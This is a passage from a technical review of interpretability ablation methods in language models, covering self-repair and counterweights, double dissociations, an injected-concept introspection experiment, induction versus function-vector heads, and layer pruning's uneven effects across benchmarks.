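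One reason for the difference is that the intact 410M model suppresses the correct name more. Its copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so their suppression can fall further when another head is ablated. Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in larger models in the OPT family, but they tested only IOI prompts. An ablation score may therefore understate a head's contribution by very different amounts in two models that perform the task equally well.

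However, fixing the later heads doesn't isolate the direct effect. In the 2.8B model, the output fell by twice as much as the ablated heads had contributed. The fixed heads also feed into later computation, and their intact outputs may no longer suit a stream from which the retrieved name is largely missing.

### Does the compensation exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components follow the same rule before and after an earlier one is ablated, rather than starting to do something new, as the words "backup" and "repair" imply. On their account, many later components already oppose the earlier component's signal in the intact model, and the ablation only removes what they were opposing.

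One ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, because it gives only one altered value of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

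In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry much of the verdict. Setting the core to its activation on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. To put every possible replacement on a single scale, let m be the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

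λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the activation is 6 on the current statement and 2 on its partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1, and replacing it with the partner's 2 gives −1. The midpoint, 4, gives 0 because it favours neither verdict. A replacement value of 5 gives 0.5, so half of the original signal remains. Zero ablation gives 2 × (4 − 0) / −4 = −2. This is beyond the counterfactual dose of −1, so zero ablation pushes the model towards the wrong verdict harder than the partner's activation would.

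The same ablation can give very different doses on different statements. If the two activations are 6 and 5, zero ablation gives a dose of −11. Mean ablation has the same problem, because a small gap between the two activations magnifies any distance between the average and the midpoint. Some of the variation in measured self-repair could therefore come from researchers unknowingly applying different doses.

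Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of the model respond to each dose. They call these parts directions. Most are single neurons, and the rest are fixed patterns in the output of a head or an MLP block. At each dose, they swapped a direction's activation for its value on the partner statement, taken from a run with the core's signal altered in the mirror-image way. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, E. They found that it follows an approximately straight line,

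E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. Suppose a counterweight has an own contribution of 0.2 and a slope of −0.7. It lowers the margin by 0.5 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.2 at dose 0 and by 0.9 at dose −1. In an ordinary ablation study it would seem to have switched sides to rescue the verdict, although its rule never changed.

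Sixty-eight of the 81 directions downstream of the core had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical prediction error was 9% of the direction's range. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so the result shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve.

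Some counterweights hide a substantial effect. In Gemma, with the core at a dose of −1, one such neuron accounted for 31% of the remaining margin on true statements, whereas the strongest counterweight in Llama accounted for less than 2%.

They also checked whether rescaling could explain the changes and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the check covered one neuron in each of three models and altered the core by swapping activations, which needn't shrink the residual stream as deletion often does. Rescaling also can't turn a harmful contribution into a helpful one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

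The evidence is stronger for a fixed, proportional response than for the claim that every counterweight opposes the core in the intact model. For example, a direction with an own contribution of 0.7 and a slope of −0.7 would count as a counterweight, even though it contributes nothing when the model is intact and 0.7 at dose 0, much like a true backup. The response also levels off at doses below −1, so the line can't reliably predict the effect of a zero ablation at −2, let alone −11.

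The evidence for the account is also narrow. It comes from a single true/false task, apart from a check on GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten IOI heads within reach of the intervention followed the law and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions in advance by their vocabulary, keeping those that most strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may be quite different among the rest of a model's neurons.

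### Redundancy and interaction

Two components can also hide each other's effects, as the inputs to an OR circuit do. Suppose heads A and B can each supply a signal that adds 2 logits to the output, and the signal from one head is enough for the full increase. Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 2 logits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure such dependence with interaction terms. The term for one component, its noising effect minus its denoising effect, covers its dependence on the rest of the model as a whole. For two components, the cross-interaction is

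effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In the example, this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A positive value means that each head matters more once the other is ablated, and a negative value means that each matters less, as happens when one head uses the other's output.

They measured both terms in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, using sentences about three unrelated people as the corrupted prompts. Four of the backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th of the model's 144 heads by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. The usual approach, noising heads one at a time and selecting the top ones, could easily miss them.

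The regular name movers don't explain why three of these four seem redundant, since noising the name movers as a group changed the effect of each of the three by at most 0.02 logits. The clearest backup was head 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were noised, even though it had only a small interaction with the model as a whole. Another backup head, 11.2, lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the normal run but raised it by 0.24 when the name movers were noised. A head's interaction with the whole model therefore doesn't show which other heads can replace it.

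Other pairs of heads act in series. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on the signal from the earlier ones. The harm done by the negative name movers also depends on other heads. Noising one S-inhibition head halved this harm, and one of the two negative name movers became helpful when the regular name movers were removed.

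Ablating several components together can do more damage than ablating any one of them, even if they aren't redundant. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they ablated any one MLP block except the first, but not after they ablated all the later blocks together. The blocks might be able to replace one another, or each might contribute so little that the model can still do the task without it. Comparing the drop in performance from the joint ablation with the sum of the drops from the single ablations would help distinguish these explanations.

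Testing every combination is rarely possible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the number keeps growing with group size. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers without such a search because they already knew which three heads did the same job, so they removed those three together.

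## How can several metrics separate stages of processing?

To work out which step of a task a component serves, researchers can compare its effects on outcomes that depend on different steps. Suppose a model has to detect something unusual and then name it. If an ablation impairs detection but not naming, the component probably serves the detection step. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage harms one outcome much more than another, and a double dissociation when damage elsewhere also does the reverse.

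### Dissociations in brain-damaged patients

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 to solve a problem that *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If it doesn't impair the ability to do so by touch, the temporal lobes might be specialised for vision, or they might serve both senses, with vision more easily disrupted. An injury elsewhere that impaired touch but spared vision would make the second explanation much less likely.

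H.M. and another patient, K.F., form a double dissociation of memory. H.M. couldn't commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was normal, and he could repeat six digits. After a severe head injury, K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, yet he performed normally on a test of long-term learning. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that memories reach the long-term store by passing through the short-term one. H.M.'s case fits this theory, because he could have lost only the later step, but K.F.'s case doesn't, because damage to the short-term store should have impaired his long-term learning too.

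The same reasoning applies to stages in a network. If step 1 feeds step 2, ablating step 2 harms only the final outcome, while ablating step 1 harms both step 1's result and the final outcome. An ablation can harm step 1's result alone only if the signal has another route to step 2 or the experimenter supplies the missing result. Stages that really run in sequence may therefore produce only a single dissociation.

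### Difficulty and ceilings

A single dissociation may only mean that one test is harder than the other. Davies quotes the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Likewise, if removing layers harms a language model's reasoning more than its other skills, reasoning may just be more sensitive to damage. A ceiling effect can also produce a single dissociation. If a model favors the correct answer by a wide margin on one task and a narrow margin on another, it may lose accuracy only on the second.

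Even two dissociations in opposite directions can come from different amounts of the same damage. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who have lost 25% and 70% of a single mental resource, such as attention. Scores on task A fall in proportion to the loss. Scores on task C hardly change until the loss passes 30%, then drop steeply. With made-up scores, the result might look like this:

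| Patient | Resource left | Task A | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 30% | 30 | 5 |

Patient 1 does better on task C than on task A, and patient 2 does the reverse. Patient 1 also does better than patient 2 on both tasks, as one would expect if patient 2 were simply more impaired, so the pattern only resembles a double dissociation.

Comparing the patients on each task rules this out if patient 1 does better than patient 2 on one task and worse on the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose scores on both tasks depend on one quantity p, so that C = f(p) and D = g(p), and neither score ever falls when p rises. If C is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, then p must be lower in condition 1. If D is higher in condition 1, then p must be higher there. Since p can't be both lower and higher, no single quantity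 can explain both scores in this way.

In an ablation study, the two conditions are two different ablations, and the gaps between them have to be larger than chance would produce. Bates and colleagues add that a gap is more surprising when the two scores are highly correlated across patients. A patient with two moderate scores that diverge can then be more unusual than one with two extreme scores that agree. For a network, ablating random components could provide this baseline. If two metrics nearly always drop together under random ablation, even a modest gap between them is worth explaining.

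### What a double dissociation leaves open

Ruling out a single quantity doesn't show that a system has a separate module for each task. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one small network to produce the past tense of regular verbs, such as "like", and exceptions. They then trained it again with one of two handicaps. In one, they removed 80% of its connections before training. In the other, they often left the regular ending out of the training examples, as it might be missing for a child who has trouble hearing it.

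| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Ending often missing | 38% | 97% |

The results pass the stricter test, since each impaired network does better than the other on one kind of verb. But a single network handled both kinds, with no module for either. A lack of connections makes the network worse at irregular verbs because it has to recognise particular combinations of sounds to get them right. It does worse on regular verbs when it rarely encounters their ending.

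These handicaps affected learning, whereas an ablation damages a network that has already learned. McClelland and Lupyan also describe a closer parallel, David Plaut's 1995 simulation of reading for meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections. Damaging those connections impaired the reading of concrete words more, and damaging the feed-forward connections impaired the reading of abstract words more, although the network used both sets for all words. Davies makes the general point that two parts can both be necessary for two tasks and still produce a double dissociation, if each task relies more heavily on a different part.

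*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that opposite impairments can come from overlapping sets of components. It searched language models for sets of attention heads whose removal would produce different profiles of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Across 13 comparisons, each between the sets for two profiles, the paired sets shared 517 heads in total, about three times the 165 expected by chance. In one Pythia model, the set for the Wernicke profile was a single head, which was also one of the 578 heads in the set for the Broca profile. Some of the overlap comes from how the search ordered heads that had no measurable effect of their own.

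Inferences from brain damage also rest on what Davies calls the subtractivity assumption, that damage removes components but adds no new ones, so the remaining components work as before. Self-repair complicates this assumption in a language model, since ablating a component may seem to spare an outcome only because other components compensate for the loss. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate components only if separate components explain the results better than the alternatives do.

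### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses several metrics to study a task that appears to have two steps. The experiment comes from earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream while the model answers a question about whether it detects an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought is about.

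Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. To make the bread vector, the researchers recorded the stream at layer 37 for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average over 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this vector to the stream at layer 37, and did the same for 499 other concepts. Another language model judged the answers, which gave four rates:

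- The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection on which the model reports one.
- The false-positive rate is the share of trials without an injection on which it reports one anyway.
- The introspection rate is the share of trials with an injection on which it both reports the injection and names the right concept.
- The forced identification rate is the share of trials with an injection on which it names the concept after the researchers have started its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about".

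The introspection rate alone can't show which step an ablation harms. If the model detects 40% of injections and names 60% of those correctly, the rate is 24%. It would fall to 12% if either the detection rate or the naming rate halved. Forced identification tests naming separately by supplying the "yes", so the model can name a concept it would not have reported.

Lindsey and the paper treat detecting an injection as a more interesting ability than naming the injected concept. Adding a bread vector near the end of a model makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may name the concept correctly without any special mechanism. To detect the injection, the model has to respond to a mismatch between its internal state and the rest of the conversation.

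### Why the detection rate needs a control

Gemma's base model, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection on about 40% of trials that had one. The assistant version had a similar detection rate at the same setting. By this metric alone, the two models are about equally good at detecting injections.

But the base model also reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about the same rate as on trials with one, so its answers did not distinguish the two. The assistant version had no false positives. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives −2.7 percentage points for the base model and 38.2 for the assistant.

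Even the false-positive rate of zero depends on the prompt. Each question includes a trial number, and the researchers measured the rate on trials 1 to 10. They found that some numbers outside this range caused false reports, and that "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

Comparing the rates can also show what kind of change an intervention makes. The researchers removed a direction in the stream that makes the model refuse requests, then repeated the test with a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%, so most of the gain was real. The introspection rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, so the share of reported injections for which the model named the concept correctly changed little, from about 43% to 38%. Removing the refusal direction seems to have made the model much more likely to report an injection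 but no better at naming the concept.

If an ablation lowers the detection rate, the model may have lost information about the injection, or it may just have become more inclined to say "no". A false-positive rate that was already zero can't show which happened, because it can't fall any further. Testing the ablated model on ordinary questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help distinguish the two explanations.

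### The circuit for detection

The researchers mean-ablated each layer after the injection, using averages from runs without an injection. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from a run with an injection into a run without one. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect. No layer stood out in the base model.

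They then used transcoders to split the MLP blocks into smaller parts. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" and called them gates. The gate with the strongest effect, in layer 45, normally responds to text leading up to an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". It is most active without an injection and mostly inactive when the injection is strong.

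The paper's next intervention sets the gates to their activity in a run without an injection. The paper calls this ablation, but it doesn't remove the gates, so in this report's terms it is closer to noising. Because an injection normally quiets the gates, the intervention turns them back up. It reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' quieter activity from runs with an injection into runs without one raised detection to at most 25.1%.

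Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the gates, since turning up features that favour "No" should produce more "no" answers. But choosing features by the answer they favour doesn't guarantee an effect. When the researchers ran the same tests on the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes", neither ablating nor patching them changed detection much.

The gates can't detect an injection by themselves. The main gate becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it. But a single feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if pushing the stream in one direction lowers its activity, pushing it in the opposite direction should raise it. The paper therefore proposes an earlier stage of "evidence carriers", features that suppress the gates and that each become more active when an injection pushes the stream in a particular direction.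 With enough carriers covering different directions, almost any strong injection will suppress the gates.

Another experiment supports this account. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model usually detected, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. For 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections. If detection depended on one direction in the stream, the model could detect at most one of them.

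The proposed circuit for detection has two stages:

1. The injection activates evidence carriers, mostly in layers just after 37. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and changes of topic.
2. The carriers suppress the gates, which lie in layers 45 to 61. With the gates quiet, the default "No" weakens and the model can report the injection.

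For six example concepts, resetting the main gate's carriers roughly doubled its activity, which confirms the link between the stages. But the evidence was spread across hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them was necessary or sufficient.

### Is identification a separate stage?

According to the paper, the model names concepts through largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The best evidence from ablation is that resetting features harmed forced identification much less than detection:

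| Features reset | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of detections but only a fifth of correct identifications. The model evidently still had information about concepts it no longer reported detecting. This fits the proposed circuit, because the gates control whether the model says "yes" and the forced test supplies the "yes". Some ordinary responses show a similar split. After one injection of "mirrors", the model denied noticing anything but went on to discuss the limits of self-perception.

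This is only a single dissociation. The researchers also measured forced identification after ablating each layer, but they report no component whose ablation harms identification and spares detection. Detection could therefore be the harder test. It has a lower starting rate, and the signal has to overcome a default "No", so a moderately weakened signal might be too weak for detection but still carry enough information to name the concept.

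Resetting the gates harmed detection more than resetting the carriers did, while resetting the carriers did more harm to identification, as one would expect if the carriers hold information about the concept and the gates mainly control the report. This meets the stricter test for a double dissociation, but the two detection rates differ by only 3.7 points. Each rate comes from 10 trials on each of 100 concepts, and detection varies greatly between concepts, so the difference could easily be chance.

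Varying the injection layer gives clearer evidence that the two abilities differ. Detection is highest for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification keeps rising towards the late layers. If both depended only on the strength of the injected signal, one wouldn't fall as the other rose. But this doesn't show that the model has a dedicated stage for identification, because a late injection may act directly on the output. The paper acknowledges this when it explains why identification is the easier ability to account for.

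*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites behavioural work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in which models could detect that something was wrong but often made up the concept instead of identifying it. To establish a separate identification stage, researchers would need to find components whose removal produces this pattern.

### Two measures of learning from context

Researchers who use two metrics for what seems to be the same ability can disagree about which attention heads it depends on. This happened with in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. In an influential 2022 paper, Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that in-context learning depends mainly on induction heads like those in the IOI circuit, which help a model repeat whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

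Later work identified another candidate, function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. If researchers take a function vector from prompts of antonym pairs and add it to a prompt with no examples, the model can start to produce antonyms.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence, measured on random sequences of 50 tokens that repeat once. For the function-vector score, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average on correct prompts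 ā, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer y:

score = p(y | shuffled prompt, head output ← ā) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

This is a form of denoising, with an average in place of the output from one clean prompt.

They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with those that scored highest, and measured two outcomes. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new questions the model answers correctly after ten examples, measured here across 19 tasks. Token-loss difference is the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the difference is 0.4, and a larger difference means the extra context helps more.

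Ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more harm when measured by token-loss difference, although this gap shrank with size. Similarly, different groups of heads controlled accuracy and logit difference in Xu's OLMoE experiment.

This is partly because the right answer in Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tests doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt. After "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model given "big" can't produce "small" by copying. It has to infer the relation between the words, which function-vector heads help represent. But ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so copying can improve predictions later in a document even when there is no task to infer.

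### How much of the conflict does the metric explain?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They found that it improved during training as induction heads formed, and got worse when those heads were removed. Yin and Steinhardt consider this metric the main reason their own results conflict with these, because many readers took "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. Evidence that induction heads lower the loss late in a text doesn't show that they drive few-shot accuracy.

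The metric can't explain the whole disagreement, however. Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy in some later studies. In Yin and Steinhardt's own first experiment, it also did more harm than ablating random heads.

They traced this effect to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no overlap in seven of the 12 models, and 5% to 15% overlap in the rest. But the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Ablating the 20% of heads with the highest induction scores will therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

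They repeated the experiment, excluding induction heads in the top 2% by function-vector score and function-vector heads in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still did substantial harm. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

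The exclusion shows that larger models can manage few-shot tasks without heads that are good only at induction. Induction may still play a part, because the exclusion leaves in place heads that do both jobs, and these might rely on their induction behaviour in few-shot tasks.

The results for small models also don't fully fit Yin and Steinhardt's explanation. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of ablation affected token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. Yet Yin and Steinhardt say the original evidence linking induction heads to that metric came from small models with one to three layers. Both studies used the same metric, so the choice of metric can't explain the mismatch, but the exclusions or the different architectures could.

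Two kinds of head that show a double dissociation may still be related in how they developed. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they didn't test what happens if induction heads can't form.

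### Later experiments with both kinds of head

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of model that reuse their layers, grown and looped, with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model of the same effective depth. A grown model starts shallow and gets deeper during training by duplicating some of its layers. A looped model passes its input through the same layers more than once.

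Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, and also raised their loss on late tokens more. Function-vector heads remained important throughout, but how much few-shot performance depends on induction heads evidently varies with how a model was built as well as with its size.

The looped model also shows why token-loss difference can mislead by itself. Its loss fell more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model's did, so by that measure it used context better. But its loss fell more partly because its early predictions were worse, and it was still higher at the end of the text. Kapl and colleagues therefore report the loss at each position as well as the difference.

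*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested induction heads on repeated blocks of random tokens, which these heads should handle especially well. Models normally predict the second copy much better than the first. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. A small effect from ablating a few induction heads therefore doesn't show that copying is unimportant, because other heads may still copy. This is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's results, since they ablated up to a fifth of all heads.

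Function-vector heads may not form a single group either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule (such as A if the numbers add up to more than 7), and had them label a fifth pair. Among heads sensitive to the labels in the examples, some supported the correct answer, which Wang calls writers, and others opposed it, which Wang calls cancellers.

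The main metric was the logit difference between the correct label and the other label. In one test of Pythia-410M, zero-ablating the writers lowered this difference by 0.25, and zero-ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together left it almost unchanged, so someone who ran only that ablation could conclude that these heads did nothing.

In a test of the same model with a different family of rules, ablating both groups lowered the correct label's average lead by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen because accuracy depends only on whether the correct label leads, not on the size of the lead. Suppose the lead falls from 3 to 1 on one prompt and rises from −0.1 to 0.1 on each of two others. The average lead drops by about 0.5, but the number of correct answers rises from one to three.

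These findings don't directly overturn Yin and Steinhardt's. Wang chose the heads mainly by their direct contribution to the logits, whereas a ranking by function-vector score would tend to favour heads that support the right answer. Pythia-410M could also barely do one of the tasks, choosing correctly between two labels 54.6% of the time. The heads' roles changed with the task too, as one group opposed the right answer under one family of rules but supported it when the model had to give antonyms.

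## Why can a language model lose layers without harm on some tests and not on others?

In 2024, two groups of researchers reported that language models could lose a quarter or more of their layers and keep most of their performance on standard tests. Removing a layer is a form of zero ablation, because the layer's attention heads and MLP block then add nothing to the residual stream, which passes unchanged to the next layer. Engineers remove layers to make models smaller and faster, and call this layer pruning. Later studies found that the same kind of pruning could reduce the same models' performance far more when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

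### The evidence for redundant layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from seven open models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reasoned that a model could do without a block if the residual stream looks much the same after it as before it. Let a be the stream at the last token before the block, and b the stream after it. They calculated

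d = (1/π) arccos( a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

which is the angle between the two, scaled so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means opposite directions. They removed the block with the smallest d. They then usually "healed" the shortened model with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text.

The main test was MMLU, an exam with four options per question. As more layers were removed, accuracy stayed nearly flat, then dropped sharply to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Results were similar on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage.

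In the same paper, the loss on web text after healing rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Any amount of pruning also harmed performance on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the shallow layers probably store knowledge and that the deeper ones matter for higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning.

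Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored single layers in a similar way. Their measure, Block Influence, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it, averaged over many tokens. They removed the layers with the lowest scores, without any fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B lost 27% of its parameters and kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests. These are five of the 13:

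| Test | What the model has to do | Intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| CMNLI | Choose one of three labels | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum | Write a one-sentence summary | 19.4 | 0.7 |

The pruned model could hardly summarise, but this lowered the 13-test average by only 1.4 points. CMNLI inflates the average, because the intact model already scored no better than chance on it. That score had almost no room to fall, yet it counts as fully preserved. Llama 2 13B, a larger model, kept more of its ability to summarise, with its XSum score falling from 23.5 to 17.6.

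### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests usually don't require the model to write anything. As *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains, the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each option. For a question x and an option with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the score is

Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The prompt may list the options by letter, in which case the evaluator scores only the letters. Otherwise the evaluator scores the full text of each option without showing the model the others. Every extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators often correct for length.

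In a generation test, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and a program or another model checks it. This test is harder because the right token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose a pruned model gives 4% probability to "A", 2% each to "B", "C" and "D", and 90% to tokens that aren't answers. Likelihood scoring counts "A" as the model's choice, although the model would rarely write it. OLMoE showed a similar gap between the two kinds of scoring on the IOI task.

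In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU by the likelihood of the options, by the likelihood of a continuation, and by the answers the models generated. Both likelihood scores fell mainly when one of the first few layers was removed. The generated answers also got much worse when a middle or deep layer was removed. The models, the exam and the ablations were the same, so the difference comes from how the models had to answer.

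Song and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the network's full depth. The comparison alone doesn't establish that, because a model that could still identify the correct answer but wrote it in an unexpected form would also score lower only on the generation test.

Removing a layer can barely change a model's accuracy at choosing between given options, yet lower its accuracy at producing even a single word. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed layer 17 from Qwen3-8B and tested the model on 500 examples from each of several benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which offers two ways to fill a gap in a sentence, accuracy went from 62.8% to 63.0%. On LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage, it fell from 66.2% to 49.6%.

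Pruning can still hurt performance on a test scored by likelihood. Song and colleagues found that removing any one middle or late layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B barely changed its HellaSwag score, but when Men and colleagues removed many layers together from Llama 2 7B, its score on the same test fell by 18 points.

### Three explanations for the losses in maths

Song and colleagues found some of the largest losses on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy substantially, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four.

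A model that does worse on a reasoning test after losing layers may have lost the ability to reason, or a simpler skill that the reasoning needs. It may instead still reason well but repeat itself, fail to stop, or give its answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Or each token may be only slightly less reliable than before, and the errors accumulate over a long answer.

Small errors can accumulate quickly. If a model has probability p of avoiding a fatal error at each token, and errors are independent, its chance of completing an answer of T tokens is

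pᵀ

With p = 0.999, an answer of 300 tokens succeeds 74% of the time, but with p = 0.995 it succeeds only 22% of the time. On a test that needs one token, the same change would lower the success rate by 0.4 percentage points.

This formula is a simplification, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. With p = 0.999, only 5% of 3,000-token answers would succeed, yet reasoning models solve many problems with longer answers, so their errors must be rarer than one in 1,000 tokens or mostly recoverable. The formula is still useful because it predicts that, if accumulated errors were the whole explanation, a pruned model should do almost as well as the intact one on a one-token test of the same skill.

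The three layers may also matter for different reasons. Garcia found that removing layer 6 from Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by 73.9%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17. Layer 6 is evidently important for predicting text in general, not just for maths. Layer 35 is the model's last, and both 2024 studies found that models need their last layer. Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and deleting only that layer's MLP block raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this block works as part of the final step that turns the stream into a choice of token.

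Song and colleagues also removed the heads of layer 35 one at a time. For a few heads, this lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, and the paper calls them "reasoning heads". But no later layer uses the output of these heads, so they can affect the rest of a solution only through the next token the model produces. They might copy numbers from the problem or keep the answer in the right format, and a failure in either could ruin a solution.

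### Fluent answers with wrong arithmetic

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for separating the explanations. They removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, and how repetitive the models' text had become.

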